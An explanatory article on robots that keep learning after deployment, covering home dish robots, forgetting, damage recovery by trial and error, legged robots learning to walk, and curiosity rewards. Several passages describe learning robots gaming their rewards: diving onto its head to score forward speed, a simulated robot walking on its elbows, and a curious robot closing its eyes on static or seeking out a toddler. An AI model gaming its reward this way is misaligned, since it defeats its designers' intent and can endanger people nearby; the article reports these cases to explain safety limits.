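# Robots that learn from experience as animals do: prospects and safety in the home

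## What it means for a robot to keep learning after it is put to work

Robot learning is the part of robotics that studies how machines acquire skills from data and practice. Older robots instead followed movements that an engineer had written out in advance. Most robot learning stops before the robot reaches its owner. Engineers train the control software in a laboratory or a simulator, test it, and ship a version that stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it. Animals keep learning throughout their lives, as a dog does about its house and the people in it. Researchers have long wanted machines to do the same. "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience," Alan Turing said in a 1947 lecture. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, quoted the line when it honoured Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for their work on learning from reward.

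A home is a demanding place for a robot to keep learning. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday Robotics, gives the example of a robot carrying a plate from the dining table to the dishwasher. The robot has to keep track of rooms and objects that have left its camera's view, in a house where furniture moves and doors open and close.

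### How a robot learns to put dishes away

At each moment the robot's computer receives observations, such as camera images and joint angles, and perhaps a spoken instruction. A learned rule, called the policy, turns these into the robot's next action. In symbols, a = π(o, l), where π is the policy, o is the observations, l is the instruction ("put the plates in the cupboard") and a is the action. The observations are never complete. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the whole subject as decision-making under partial observability, which in a kitchen means that the robot may have to act while a stack of bowls is hidden behind a cupboard door.

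Developers usually obtain a first policy by imitation. A person steers the robot's arms through the job many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the policy to match the person's movements by reducing its error across all the recordings. *HyperVLA* (2025) gives a simple form of this error, L = (â − a)², where a is the person's action at some moment and â is the action the policy would have taken.

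A vision-language-action model is a policy of this kind, a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start from a network that already relates pictures to text, then train it on human demonstrations. Collections of these demonstrations total tens of thousands of hours, according to *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026).

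A robot that learns by imitation is limited by what its demonstrators did and how well they did it. If none of them handled a wet glass, its training gives it little guidance on how to handle one. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit. The robot tries something, receives a score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a higher score. The reward can carry very little information. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a person marks each attempt only once, at the end, with 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training aims to maximize the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that makes early success worth more than late success.

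A single score at the end of a task gives a robot little information about which of its several hundred small movements mattered. Barto and Sutton's best-known answer is temporal difference learning. Alongside the function that chooses movements, the robot learns a second function that predicts, at every step, how much reward is still to come. A rise in that prediction counts as an immediate reward. When the gripper closes firmly on the rim of a plate, the predicted chance of success goes up, and the robot learns to favor the movement that closed it long before the plate reaches the rack.

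### A frozen policy in a home that changes

A frozen policy does not change after the robot starts work, so the policy in the customer's kitchen is the one the manufacturer tested. Learning after deployment means any lasting change in a robot's behaviour that comes from its own experience in use, and an update is one such change to the policy, memory or other learned part. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the robot must also have some mechanism for starting the change itself. The wider definition is more useful for a household, because an update can cause the robot to break things even if a resident or the manufacturer started it.

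The case for continued learning rests on drift, the gradual change in the home and in the robot's body. Learned behaviour can also drift. Nguyen and colleagues trace drift to the world around the robot, its hardware, the knowledge built into its models, and the growing range of skills it needs over years of service. In an ordinary kitchen, someone may buy taller mugs, a new baby may bring a dozen bottles that need a different shelf, or a resident may decide that the good glasses no longer go in the dishwasher. A frozen policy can handle these changes only to the extent that its original training covered them.

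Wear in the joints is harder to notice, and it can greatly reduce how often a robot succeeds at its tasks. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on real robot arms with four precise tasks, including putting corn on a plate and fitting a cap on a marker. They added a constant error δ to the joints, so that when the policy commanded position a, the arm went to roughly a + δ. Average success fell from 88.8% to 7.5%, and to 5% when the joint sensors carried the error as well. With the sensor error, the joint readings look exactly as they did in training, and only the camera images show that the hand is in the wrong place.

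These figures probably overstate what a household would see in a normal month, because the researchers injected the errors on purpose and chose tasks with little room for error. A plate rack is more forgiving than a marker cap. Still, there is some evidence that natural wear also hurts performance. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) cites the developers of the model OpenVLA-OFT, who saw success on two-armed tasks drop sharply between training and a second test weeks later and blamed a few worn joints. A motor's response can also change within one evening, as it heats up or the supply voltage sags. In the paper's simulations, one policy that always completed a lifting task with cool motors completed it 57% of the time with hot ones.

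Both teams found partial remedies, but only one involves learning after deployment. Sagar and Senanayake place a small network between the policy and the motors. It reads temperature, current and voltage and strengthens or weakens each command accordingly, which raised the 57% to 90%. Engineers train this network beforehand, and its correction disappears when the motors cool, so the robot retains nothing from the experience. Zhang and colleagues compress the robot's own failed attempts into a short list of numbers that shifts the policy's later output. Using one failed attempt recovered a little under half of the lost performance, and using up to six recovered 80% to 84%. The large network doesn't change, but the robot's experience changes its behavior for as long as it keeps those numbers.

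### What "animal-inspired" covers

"Animal-inspired" refers here to the way a robot's behaviour changes with experience. Engineers have also copied animals' body shapes and gaits, but these are separate from learning. A four-legged robot can look and trot like a dog while running on a policy that no longer changes. An arm bolted to a kitchen counter resembles no animal, but it learns as animals do if it gets better at stacking bowls by trying.

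Trial and error is the oldest of these ideas borrowed from animals. Animal trainers have used rewards for thousands of years, according to ACM, and computing took the word "reward" from psychology and neuroscience. When Sutton read about machine intelligence as a student in the 1970s, he found mostly work on learning from examples, but he knew that animals learn differently: "They do things to get rewards." Neuroscience has since borrowed from computing too. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, reports neuroscientists' finding that dopamine in the brain acts much like the signal in temporal difference learning, marking a change in the predicted outcome before the outcome occurs.

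A robot can also be designed to be curious. Its software generates its own reward when the robot meets something new or gets better at predicting or doing something, so the robot explores without being given a task. A curious dish robot might open every drawer in the kitchen, which would teach it a good deal but might annoy the owner.

Pets also form habits with particular people, and a robot can similarly adjust to one resident who wants the mugs upside down and another who wants the kitchen left alone until nine. A dog with a hurt leg soon finds another way to walk, and a robot with a weak wrist might find another way to hold a pan. In both cases the robot's learning serves the same function as the animal's, but the mechanism behind it may have very little in common with a brain.

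### Where the robot keeps what it has learned

Nguyen and colleagues describe five parts of a working humanoid that experience can alter: its policy, its perception, its memory, its way of breaking a job into steps, and the model of its own body that its software relies on. Anyone who has to check or reverse a change will care more about how the robot stores it than about which part changed.

Updates to the main network are the hardest to examine. A neural network's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. A vision-language-action model has billions of weights, and retraining changes many of them slightly. No single weight records that the mugs belong on the left, so the practical way to find out what changed is to test the robot. To undo the change, engineers must restore a saved copy of an earlier network known to work. This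 is called rollback, and it discards the useful lessons along with the bad one. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, describes cases in which developers retrain only the part of the network that produces movements.

A small add-on network is easier to remove. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) uses a common form called low-rank adaptation, which writes each adapted table of weights as W = W₀ + BA. W₀ is the original table, which never changes, and B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same dimensions as W₀. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while a B and an A of width 16 hold 128,000 between them. Deleting BA restores the original policy exactly, unless someone has merged it into W₀ and kept no copy. Xu and colleagues similarly use a separate small network to adjust the movements that a frozen model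 outputs. Both kinds of add-on are still lists of numbers, so they are no easier to interpret than the main network.

A robot can keep learning without changing its neural network by storing records or written summaries of past episodes and consulting them when it acts. This experience memory can be plain text, so an entry might read "blue bowls: lower shelf, since March", and a resident could correct or delete it. The memory can also hold skills. In *ASPIRE* (2026), software agents write robot programs, run them, diagnose the failures and repair the code. A repair that works in a test run goes into a shared library for later tasks. People can inspect these entries, but it is harder to foresee everything the robot will do because of them.

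An update can draw on experience from many homes. In fleet learning, a company pools data from many robots, trains one model centrally and sends it back to all of them. A household's robot may then change overnight because of something that happened in another home.

### Fast control and slow updates

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish a fast loop from a slow one. The fast loop controls movement and takes milliseconds to seconds, during which everything the robot has learned stays fixed. The slow loop takes hours to months and turns accumulated experience into updates.

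In the fast loop, the model that Xu and colleagues build on produces 50 actions for each second of movement, and the robot carries out perhaps the first 20 before the model processes new images and plans again. If a plate starts to slip, the robot can respond in about half a second, using the policy it already has. Whether it grips wet plates differently next week depends on the slow loop.

Before a robot adopts an update, an engineer or a testing program can try it on dishes that the robot already handles well. But the time between updates is sometimes short. The method of Zhang and colleagues takes effect after one failed attempt, and the add-on of Xu and colleagues improves within minutes to a few hours of practice. A robot that learned at this pace could change several times a day.

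### Learning new things without losing old ones

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill as a side effect of learning a new one. For example, the dish robot spends a week learning to use a new dishwasher and then struggles with the cupboard it used to handle perfectly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* attributes this to networks spreading their knowledge over the same weights, so new training overwrites what was there. Brains divide learning between the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly.

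A robot that learns new tasks can lose nearly all its skill at earlier ones. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), researchers trained a large model by imitation on ten simulated tasks, one after another. Without precautions, success on a task fell by about 75 percentage points on average after training on later ones. When the researchers mixed stored samples from earlier tasks, about a fifth of the original data, into each new round, the average loss fell below one point. A few more training steps also restored skills that had seemed lost, so the network had evidently kept much of what it needed.

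Hu and colleagues reduced the loss to about one point on a similar set of tasks without replaying any old data. They used reinforcement learning instead of imitation and confined the changes to a low-rank add-on. Forgetting rose significantly when they removed either of these or the large pretrained model. Their model could already do more than half of the tasks, which left it less to learn. Both results come from simulation and from short sequences of similar tasks. They suggest that forgetting may be manageable, but neither study covered anything close to a year of work in a family kitchen.

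The more firmly a system holds on to old skills, the less readily it picks up new ones, a trade-off researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma. One method that Hu and colleagues tried penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. On one set of tasks, it ended at 66% average success, compared with 81% for plain training. Perfect retention is also the wrong goal for a robot in a home, because the robot would keep putting mugs in their old place after the household had moved them.

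### Reliability, predictability and oversight

A robot that keeps learning in the home can improve on average while losing particular abilities. For the people who live with it, it therefore matters whether an update causes regressions, which are cases that the robot handled correctly before and handles wrongly after. For example, a robot might get better at handling plates but start to drop knives, and the improvement would not make up for the added danger.

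Continued learning also affects whether people can predict what a robot will do. Residents learn from its past behaviour where the arm will swing and when to keep a toddler out of the kitchen. Each update makes that knowledge a little less dependable, even when the new behaviour is better by every measure the manufacturer uses.

The last question is who oversees what the robot learns, including who can see a change, who approves it, and who can reverse it. Rollback is one tool for this. Another is a safety filter, a separate program that checks each proposed movement and blocks or alters any that would break a safety rule. A company can also fall back on remote operation, in which a person elsewhere controls the robot, but this lets a stranger see inside the home through the robot's cameras.

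## A walking robot that recovers from damage by trial and error

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) described a six-legged robot that lost a leg and found a new way to walk about a minute later. No engineer had written a plan for that damage, and the robot did not identify what had broken. The researchers called the method Intelligent Trial and Error and compared it to the way an injured animal learns which limp hurts least. The paper circulated as a preprint in 2014, and *Nature* published it in 2015.

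Damaged robots had usually relied on sensors to identify the fault, then switched to a plan that engineers had prepared for it. This fails when the diagnosis is wrong or when engineers did not anticipate the fault. Plain trial and error avoids both problems but used to take hours, because a robot with many joints can move in too many ways to try them all.

### Filling a map with gaits

The robot had 18 motors, and each of its gaits was defined by 36 numbers that set the amplitude and timing of every leg's swing. Each number could take 21 values, which allowed more than 10⁴⁷ gaits. Cully and colleagues reduced this by sorting gaits according to only six numbers, the share of time each leg spent on the ground. With five possible values per leg, the resulting grid had 15,625 cells.

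A program then filled the grid using a simulator. It started with 400 random gaits, ran each for five simulated seconds, and recorded its speed and its cell. After that it repeatedly copied a stored gait, changed a few of its numbers at random, and simulated the result. It kept the new gait if its cell was empty or if it was faster than the gait already there. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, roughly 13,000 cells held a gait and its simulated speed. This finished grid is the map, and a manufacturer would need to build it only once per robot design. The simulated robot was always intact and on flat ground.

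### Revising the map after damage

When the real robot's performance drops past a set threshold, it picks a gait from the map, walks for about five seconds, and measures the distance with its camera. It then revises its estimates for the whole map:

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(p − P(χ))

Here x is any gait in the map and P(x) is its simulated speed. The list p holds the speeds measured so far on the damaged robot, and P(χ) holds the simulated speeds of those same gaits. The vector k gives the similarity between x and each tested gait, and the matrix K gives the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement error. The formula comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and an uncertainty for every gait. Such models usually start with the same guess for every gait, but this one uses the simulated speeds in the map as its prior, so the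 trials only have to correct for the difference between the simulator and the damaged robot.

After a single trial, and ignoring measurement error, a gait's predicted speed is its simulated speed plus its similarity to the tested gait times the surprise (measured speed minus expected speed). One failure can therefore steer the robot away from a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot tries a gait that should reach 0.30 m/s and gets 0.10, a shortfall of 0.20. The prediction for a gait with similarity 0.8, expected at 0.28, falls by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, to 0.12. The prediction for a gait with similarity 0.1, expected at 0.25, falls by only 0.02, to 0.23.

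For the next trial, the program picks the gait with the highest μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where σ is the uncertainty. After one trial, σ is √(1 − k²), which is 0.6 for the similar gait and about 0.99 for the dissimilar one. Their scores are 0.15 and 0.28, so the robot tries the dissimilar gait next. The weight of 0.05 is low because most of the exploring was already done in simulation.

The similarity of two gaits depends on how close their six numbers are. Under the paper's settings, two gaits whose numbers differ by 0.25 (a quarter of the time) for one leg and match for the other five have a similarity of about 0.75. One trial noticeably changes the estimates for roughly a tenth of the map.

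The robot stops when

max(p) ≥ 0.9 × max μ(x),

that is, when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed it still expects from any gait. In the example, the best measured speed is 0.10 and the highest expectation is 0.23, so the bar stands at 0.207 and the search goes on. If the second gait reaches 0.22 and no other gait in the map promises more, the bar drops to about 0.20 and the robot keeps that gait. Bad results lower the bar, so a badly damaged robot settles for less. The researchers also set a limit of 20 trials, which the robot reached in only 2 of 240 runs.

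### Injuries, trials and recovery times

Cully and colleagues tested the physical robot under six conditions, with 40 runs in each. The standard gait in the table is hand-designed and moves three legs at a time, and the speeds found by trial and error are medians.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by trial and error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
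| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 8 trials and 66 seconds. Most runs took under two minutes, as stated in the paper's summary, but the slowest 5% took at least 134 seconds. The undamaged robot needed 3 trials and 24 seconds, and the repaired one 3.5 trials and 29 seconds.

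Most of the recovered speed came from the map. In simulations with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 m/s after 17 trials, and picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21 m/s. Without a map, the same statistical search had to work directly on the 36 numbers and reached 0.04 m/s, and only 0.08 m/s after 150 trials. The researchers ran this comparison in simulation because on the real robot it would have taken months and repeatedly worn out or broken the machine.

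A second experiment is closer to household work. Researchers jammed or offset some of the joints of an eight-joint arm in 14 different ways, and the arm then had to drop a ball into a bin. In 12 of these conditions it got within 5 cm of the bin's centre in every run. In the other two it did so 60% and 80% of the time, because a robot of this kind can adapt only by using behaviours in its map, and the movements that would have worked were not there.

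### Learning to walk with no map at all

Seven years later, two teams at Berkeley showed that a four-legged robot can learn to walk from scratch in the real world, without a simulator. Both teams used reinforcement learning on the Unitree A1, a commercial robot about the size of a dog.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) had the robot learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of its actions. The policy then practised mostly on the model's predictions, so each second of real movement supported a lot of simulated practice. The robot started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, stood up some 20 minutes later, and walked after about an hour. The researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a large pole, and within 10 more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The published learning curve comes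 from a single training run, and a person had to move the robot whenever it reached the edge of the training area.

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, got the robot walking in 20 minutes without a world model. It learned to walk in all four runs on flat ground, and also on a foam mattress, a lawn, a hiking trail and a layer of bark about a foot deep. The robot moved at random for the first minute. The computer then updated the policy after every action, 20 times a second. After 10 minutes the robot was taking large steps and losing its balance, and after 15 it was walking more cautiously.

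Preparation contributed a lot to the speed of that result. The robot started on its feet, and a policy trained earlier got it up after each fall. Smith and colleagues also confined each joint to a narrow range around the standing pose. In simulation, a robot without this restriction made no progress. They first rewarded forward speed as measured from the robot's own body, and the robot learned to dive onto its head, because falling in that direction counted as moving forward fast. They fixed this by measuring speed along the ground.

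Earlier work had reduced the need for a human helper. *Exploring Nature-Inspired Robot Agility* (Peng and Ha, 2020) describes a robot that learned to walk forwards and backwards, always practising whichever direction led back to the middle of its training area. The training method limited falls but could not rule them out, and when the robot fell, a separate program stood it up again.

### A second policy that takes over before a fall

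*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-legged robot that learns using two policies. A learner policy practises the task, and a recovery policy, trained beforehand to regain stability as fast as possible, takes control when the robot comes close to falling, much as a driving instructor can use a second brake pedal. The robot counts as close to falling when it enters a defined set of states, for instance with its body too low or tilted too far.

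Deciding when to give control back to the learner is harder. If the learner took over as soon as the robot was upright, it might tip the robot again at once, and the two policies would keep swapping. So a simplified physics model first predicts the next few steps under the learner, which gets control back only if none of those steps enters the danger set. The learner also loses one point of reward each time the recovery policy acts, which trains it to avoid situations that need recovery.

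An older method, *Recovery RL* (2020), also uses one policy for the task and another for recovery, but it learns from earlier data which states are dangerous. Yang and colleagues preferred a physics model because a learned predictor can be wrong about states it has never encountered. In their simulations, the robot fell 48.6% less often on average than with earlier methods.

The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. Yang (2022) breaks this down by task in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*. The robot never fell while learning an energy-saving walk or a narrow "catwalk" gait, but it fell four times while learning to balance on two legs. The recovery policy's share of control dropped from 20% to almost nothing in the energy-saving walk, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% in the balancing task. When a skill is hard, the robot may therefore spend most of its practice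 time under the recovery policy's control.

This method protects the robot from falling but includes no specific protection for bystanders. During the balancing task, the robot caught itself by putting its two raised legs down and outward. In a hallway, that movement could hit someone's ankle.

### Walkers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently continued to develop methods both with and without a prepared map. *Gait in Eight* (2025) describes a physical four-legged robot that learns to walk in every direction.

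Other researchers have copied animal bodies as well as animal learning. In a tendon-driven robot, motors pull on cords that cross the joints, much as muscles do. *A Robotic Leg, Born Without Prior Knowledge, Learns to Walk* (Harrison and Blumenthal, 2019) describes one such leg at the University of Southern California, which learned a walking movement after five minutes of "motor babbling", the random movement by which babies are thought to discover their limbs. Unlike in curiosity-driven learning, the robot gets no reward for babbling. The babbling provides examples of which pulls produce which movements, and a small neural network learns from them which pulls will produce a desired movement.

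Azadjou, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware Implementation of a Zero-Prior-Knowledge Approach to Lifelong Learning in Kinematic Control*, extended this to four legs. After five minutes of babbling and 15 practice rounds of 20 seconds, the average joint error fell from 65.4° to 9.3°. The robot hung in the air throughout, so it learned to move its legs in a walking pattern but never had to carry its weight or keep its balance. The 2015 robot did both, but only after two weeks of simulation.

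Each leg in the project learned from its own random experience and developed its own style of walking. The lab's head, Francisco Valero-Cuevas, spoke of "the dainty walker, the lazy walker, the champ". A family used to a robot that learned this way could not assume that a replacement of the same model would move like the old one.

Torque-based robots imitate a different feature of muscle. Most learned walkers, including the A1 in both Berkeley experiments, output a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller moves the joint towards it. If an obstacle stops the leg short of its target, the motor keeps pushing. A torque-based policy sets the turning force directly, which makes it easier for the leg to give way. Researchers have trained such policies in simulation, using a learning process modelled on how animals develop, and run them on real robots over slippery ground and through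 narrow passages. The policy stops learning once it is on the real robot, and its benefit near people comes from softer contact.

Two simulation studies from October 2026 test assumptions behind the 2015 method. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, asked whether a gait that does well in a short test keeps working. Kim's six-legged robot chose among 24 gaits using predictions of how each would hold up over repeated use, and nobody put it back on its feet between trials. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, it ended 0.106 higher than a baseline inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error, and very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points less common. It ended only 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its old gait, which implies that the baseline did slightly worse on average than no adaptation. The baseline is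 a weak stand-in for the original, since it had 24 gaits instead of 13,000 and tested each for at most a second and a half. The result still gives reason not to trust a brief trial, but even Kim's method left the robot walking poorly after it lost all or part of a leg.

In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang (2026) tested whether a robot needs the map at all. The simulated robots were small soft bodies built from blocks, with a fifth of their actuators stuck. Each had nine trials and no prepared gaits apart from its old one. Under the worse of two damage patterns, 69 of 75 new bodies improved. This conflicts less with the 2015 result than it seems to, because Zhang's search started from a gait that had worked before the damage and changed only the timing of each actuator. The search is much harder for a robot with 36 numbers to set and no good starting point.

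### How safe is a prepared repertoire near people?

Choosing from a repertoire is safer than open-ended search in two ways. It needs far less experimenting. The six-legged robot typically made eight short walks, while the A1 in *A Walk in the Park* took nearly 20,000 actions, many of which ended in falls. A simulator can also rule out some bad movements beforehand. The 2015 arm's map contained no posture in which the intact arm hit itself, so the researchers ran its choices directly on the hardware. When they searched without a map, the arm would have hit itself so often that they had to check each movement in simulation first.

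A repertoire is also finite, so it can be reviewed in full, unlike a policy that is still changing. A manufacturer could pay someone to watch video of every gait and delete any that look dangerous. At five seconds each, 13,000 gaits come to about 18 hours of video.

The map would contain some gaits to delete, because the program that fills it keeps the fastest gait in each cell, however strange. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes one that the Cully team found in the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

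Reviewing the videos would still miss the main danger, which is that damage changes what a gait does. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues tested this in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), which shares an author with the original paper. They had a simulated humanoid crawl with jammed joints and set a limit on the total force of its contacts with the ground. With the 2015 method, about 29 of every 30 trials exceeded the limit, as did most of the gaits the robot finally chose. The robot took these movements from a map of about 1,500 behaviours prepared in advance, so preparation alone gave almost no protection.

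The 2015 method scores gaits only by speed. When the six-legged robot flipped over, its camera gave nonsensical distances, and the researchers recorded any impossible reading as zero. A flip therefore counted as a slow gait, no worse than standing still, even though flipping over is much more dangerous near a small child.

Papaspyros and colleagues added safety to the criteria for choosing each trial. Their version stores each behaviour's contact force in the map and multiplies the behaviour's expected improvement by the probability that it stays within a force limit. Unsafe trials fell to under 10 in 30 for three kinds of damage and to 14 in 30 for the fourth. This is a large gain for an expensive robot, but that many unsafe trials would still be far too many in a home. The limit also protects only the robot's own body. A household version would need limits on what could hurt a person, such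 as the speed and reach of a limb, which none of these experiments measured.

Stricter limits reduce performance. Zhang checked what would happen if a soft robot could adopt a new gait only when it strained the body no more than the old one did, and found that the robots kept 48.7% of their average improvement. The rule applies only to the gait a robot ends up with, not to the trials, which Zhang does not claim are safe.

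When and where a home robot runs its trials may matter as much as the list it chooses from. In the 2015 design, a drop in performance starts the trials automatically, wherever the robot is. A robot with a jammed elbow and a pan in its gripper could instead put the pan down, report the fault, and wait until someone had cleared the room before starting its trials.

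## Curious robots and robot pets

The walking robots practised a task that researchers had chosen for them, and most of their reward came from speed. A curious robot also earns reward for finding things out. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the total reward at each step as

r = rₑ + βrᵢ

where rₑ is the ordinary reward for getting a job done, rᵢ is the curiosity reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts.

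The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. Before each action the robot predicts what its sensors will register next, and the larger the error, the larger the reward. The first time it opens a kitchen drawer, it doesn't expect the forks inside, so the reward is high. After twenty pulls the prediction is accurate, the reward has faded, and the robot moves on to another drawer. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this kind of reward in 1991, according to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026). It helps most where ordinary reward is rare. A robot rewarded only when a plate reaches the rack could wave its arm for weeks and get nothing, but it can earn curiosity reward from its first movement.

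### Curiosity in a simulated robot

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), a study from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), measured how much curiosity helps simulated robots learn to obey short commands. *Science Advances* published it in July 2026. Each robot resembled a truck crane, with two wheels, a jointed arm, 16 touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. Each command combined one of six verbs, six colours and five objects, as in "push left blue dumbbell", for a total of 180 commands. The researchers trained the robots on 60 commands and tested them on the other 120, which recombined words from the first 60.

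An attempt lasted up to 30 steps. Whenever the robot achieved any of the possible goals, a "feedback voice" named it, even if it was the wrong one, but only the commanded goal earned the task reward. The full reward at each step was

r + ηD + αH

Here r is the task reward, and η and α are weights. H is higher when the robot varies its movements more. D measures how much a new observation changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation. If that estimate were a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and only its value changed, D would be half the square of the change. An observation that moved the estimate by 2 would add 2 to the reward before weighting, and one that moved it by 0.2 would add 0.02. Training adjusts the network's predictive part to keep D small and the policy to find actions that make D large, which pushes the robot away from what it can already predict.

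After 60,000 training iterations, robots with the curiosity term D carried out 85.1% of the unpractised commands, compared with 41% for robots without it. The robots without it reached 80.8% when trained for twice as long, so curiosity roughly halved the practice needed to learn nearly as much. Curious robots did much worse with a smaller range of commands, carrying out only 29% of the unpractised ones when there were 48 possible commands instead of 180.

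Midway through training, the curious robots often wandered off task. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes them knocking objects over. "We didn't tell the robot to play around like a child," Tinker said. The reward probably explains this behavior, since a falling object changes what the robot sees and feels in ways that are hard to predict. By the end of training, the robots went quickly to their goals. A robot still in the earlier phase could knock over glasses in a kitchen, so a manufacturer would want that phase to be over before delivery.

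The robots' predictions were also poor at that stage. In one test, the researchers showed a robot only the first camera image of an attempt and then let it act on its own predictions. Halfway through training, it wandered about and predicted images of an object that did not exist. When fully trained, it touched the top of a yellow pillar in the same test.

### Worse before better

In a follow-up, Tinker and colleagues swapped the meanings of two commands. A robot now earned its reward for "watch magenta pillar" by going near the green pole, and for "be near green pole" by watching the magenta pillar. All other commands kept their usual meanings. Nine of the ten robots improved on the swapped commands, then got worse, then recovered to a higher level than before. Without the swap, all ten robots improved steadily on the same two commands.

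The likely cause is overgeneralisation, as when a child who used to say "went" starts saying "goed". Early in training, a robot learns each command separately. Later it learns what "watch" means in general and applies that meaning to the exception too. The researchers saw this in one robot's network, which grouped "watch magenta pillar" with the other "watch" commands at 30,000 iterations and had moved it next to the "be near" commands by 60,000. Catastrophic forgetting usually happens when practice of an old skill stops, but the swapped commands stayed in the training throughout. Mixing old examples into new training may therefore not prevent this kind of dip.

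Household rules have many exceptions, such as keeping crystal out of the dishwasher when other glasses go in. Suppose a robot handles the crystal correctly for a month and the resident stops checking. As the robot gets better at loading dishwashers in general, it might start putting the crystal in too. The manufacturer could easily miss the problem. If success on two commands out of 180 fell by 50 percentage points while the other 178 gained one point each, the average success rate would still rise.

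Waiting for the robot to recover would be risky. Final success on the swapped commands averaged 51% but ranged from 5% to 90% across robots. The exceptions may also have reduced the robots' general skill, because success on unpractised commands ended at 74%, compared with 85.1% in the main experiment. Recovery was also slow. A household that gave 30 commands a day would take 500 days to reach 15,000 attempts, a quarter of the training in the study.

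Two swapped commands in a small simulated world are weak evidence of how a robot would learn in a real kitchen, and nobody knows whether a robot that learned faster would show the same dip. But the pattern is well documented in children, and older neural networks that learned English past tenses also showed it. For an important exception, a written entry in the robot's experience memory or a fixed rule would probably be more reliable than practice.

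### Why a curious robot might stare at a television

Raw prediction error is a poor reward because some things remain unpredictable however long a robot studies them. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004) give the example of a television showing "snow". Watching longer doesn't help to predict the next speckle, so a robot rewarded for its errors would stay in front of the screen for hours. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) add the more dangerous example of a robot that keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. In a family home, such a robot might seek out a toddler, who may be harder to predict than anything else in the room.

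Schmidhuber also suggested an answer in 1991, which was to reward the robot when its predictions improve. Its predictions of static do not improve, so watching static earns no reward. Oudeyer and colleagues pointed out a loophole in versions that compare the latest error with the one just before it. A robot could repeatedly look at the static and close its eyes. Each time it closed them, the picture would change from unpredictable to plain black, and the error would drop although the robot had learned nothing.

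Their own method compares each situation only with similar ones. The software sorts the robot's experience into regions and splits a region in two once it holds more than 50 examples. Progress within a region is

LP = Ē(earlier) − Ē(recent)

where Ē is the average prediction error over a run of examples from that region. Suppose the error for watching static stays at 0.5, the error with eyes closed stays at 0, and the error for pawing at a toy falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Only the toy shows progress, so the robot paws at the toy. It picks the action that promises the most progress about four times in five and otherwise acts at random.

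The team tried this on AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which they placed on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The dog could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite, and it started with no information about which action suited which toy. At first it acted at random. Then it mostly looked around, and later it bit and bashed in all directions. Eventually it turned towards the toys, and in the end it often bit the one it could bite and bashed the other. It sometimes did so 30 times as often as a robot acting at random, although no reward depended on either action.

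Each run on the real robot took several hours, so for the 2007 paper the researchers built a simulator from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. All the simulated robots reached a period when they often succeeded at biting, and 78% reached one when they often succeeded at bashing. Only 34% went through the full sequence of stages that the researchers considered typical. Two identical curious robots could develop in different ways, as could the tendon-driven legs that learned by babbling.

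Progress is hard to measure from a single example. Bhaskara and Wang tested several rewards in a simulated grid where half the squares always showed the same pattern and the other half showed random noise. They measured the prediction error remaining on the learnable half after 35,000 steps.

| What the software rewarded | Remaining error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Progress after one training step | 2.94 |
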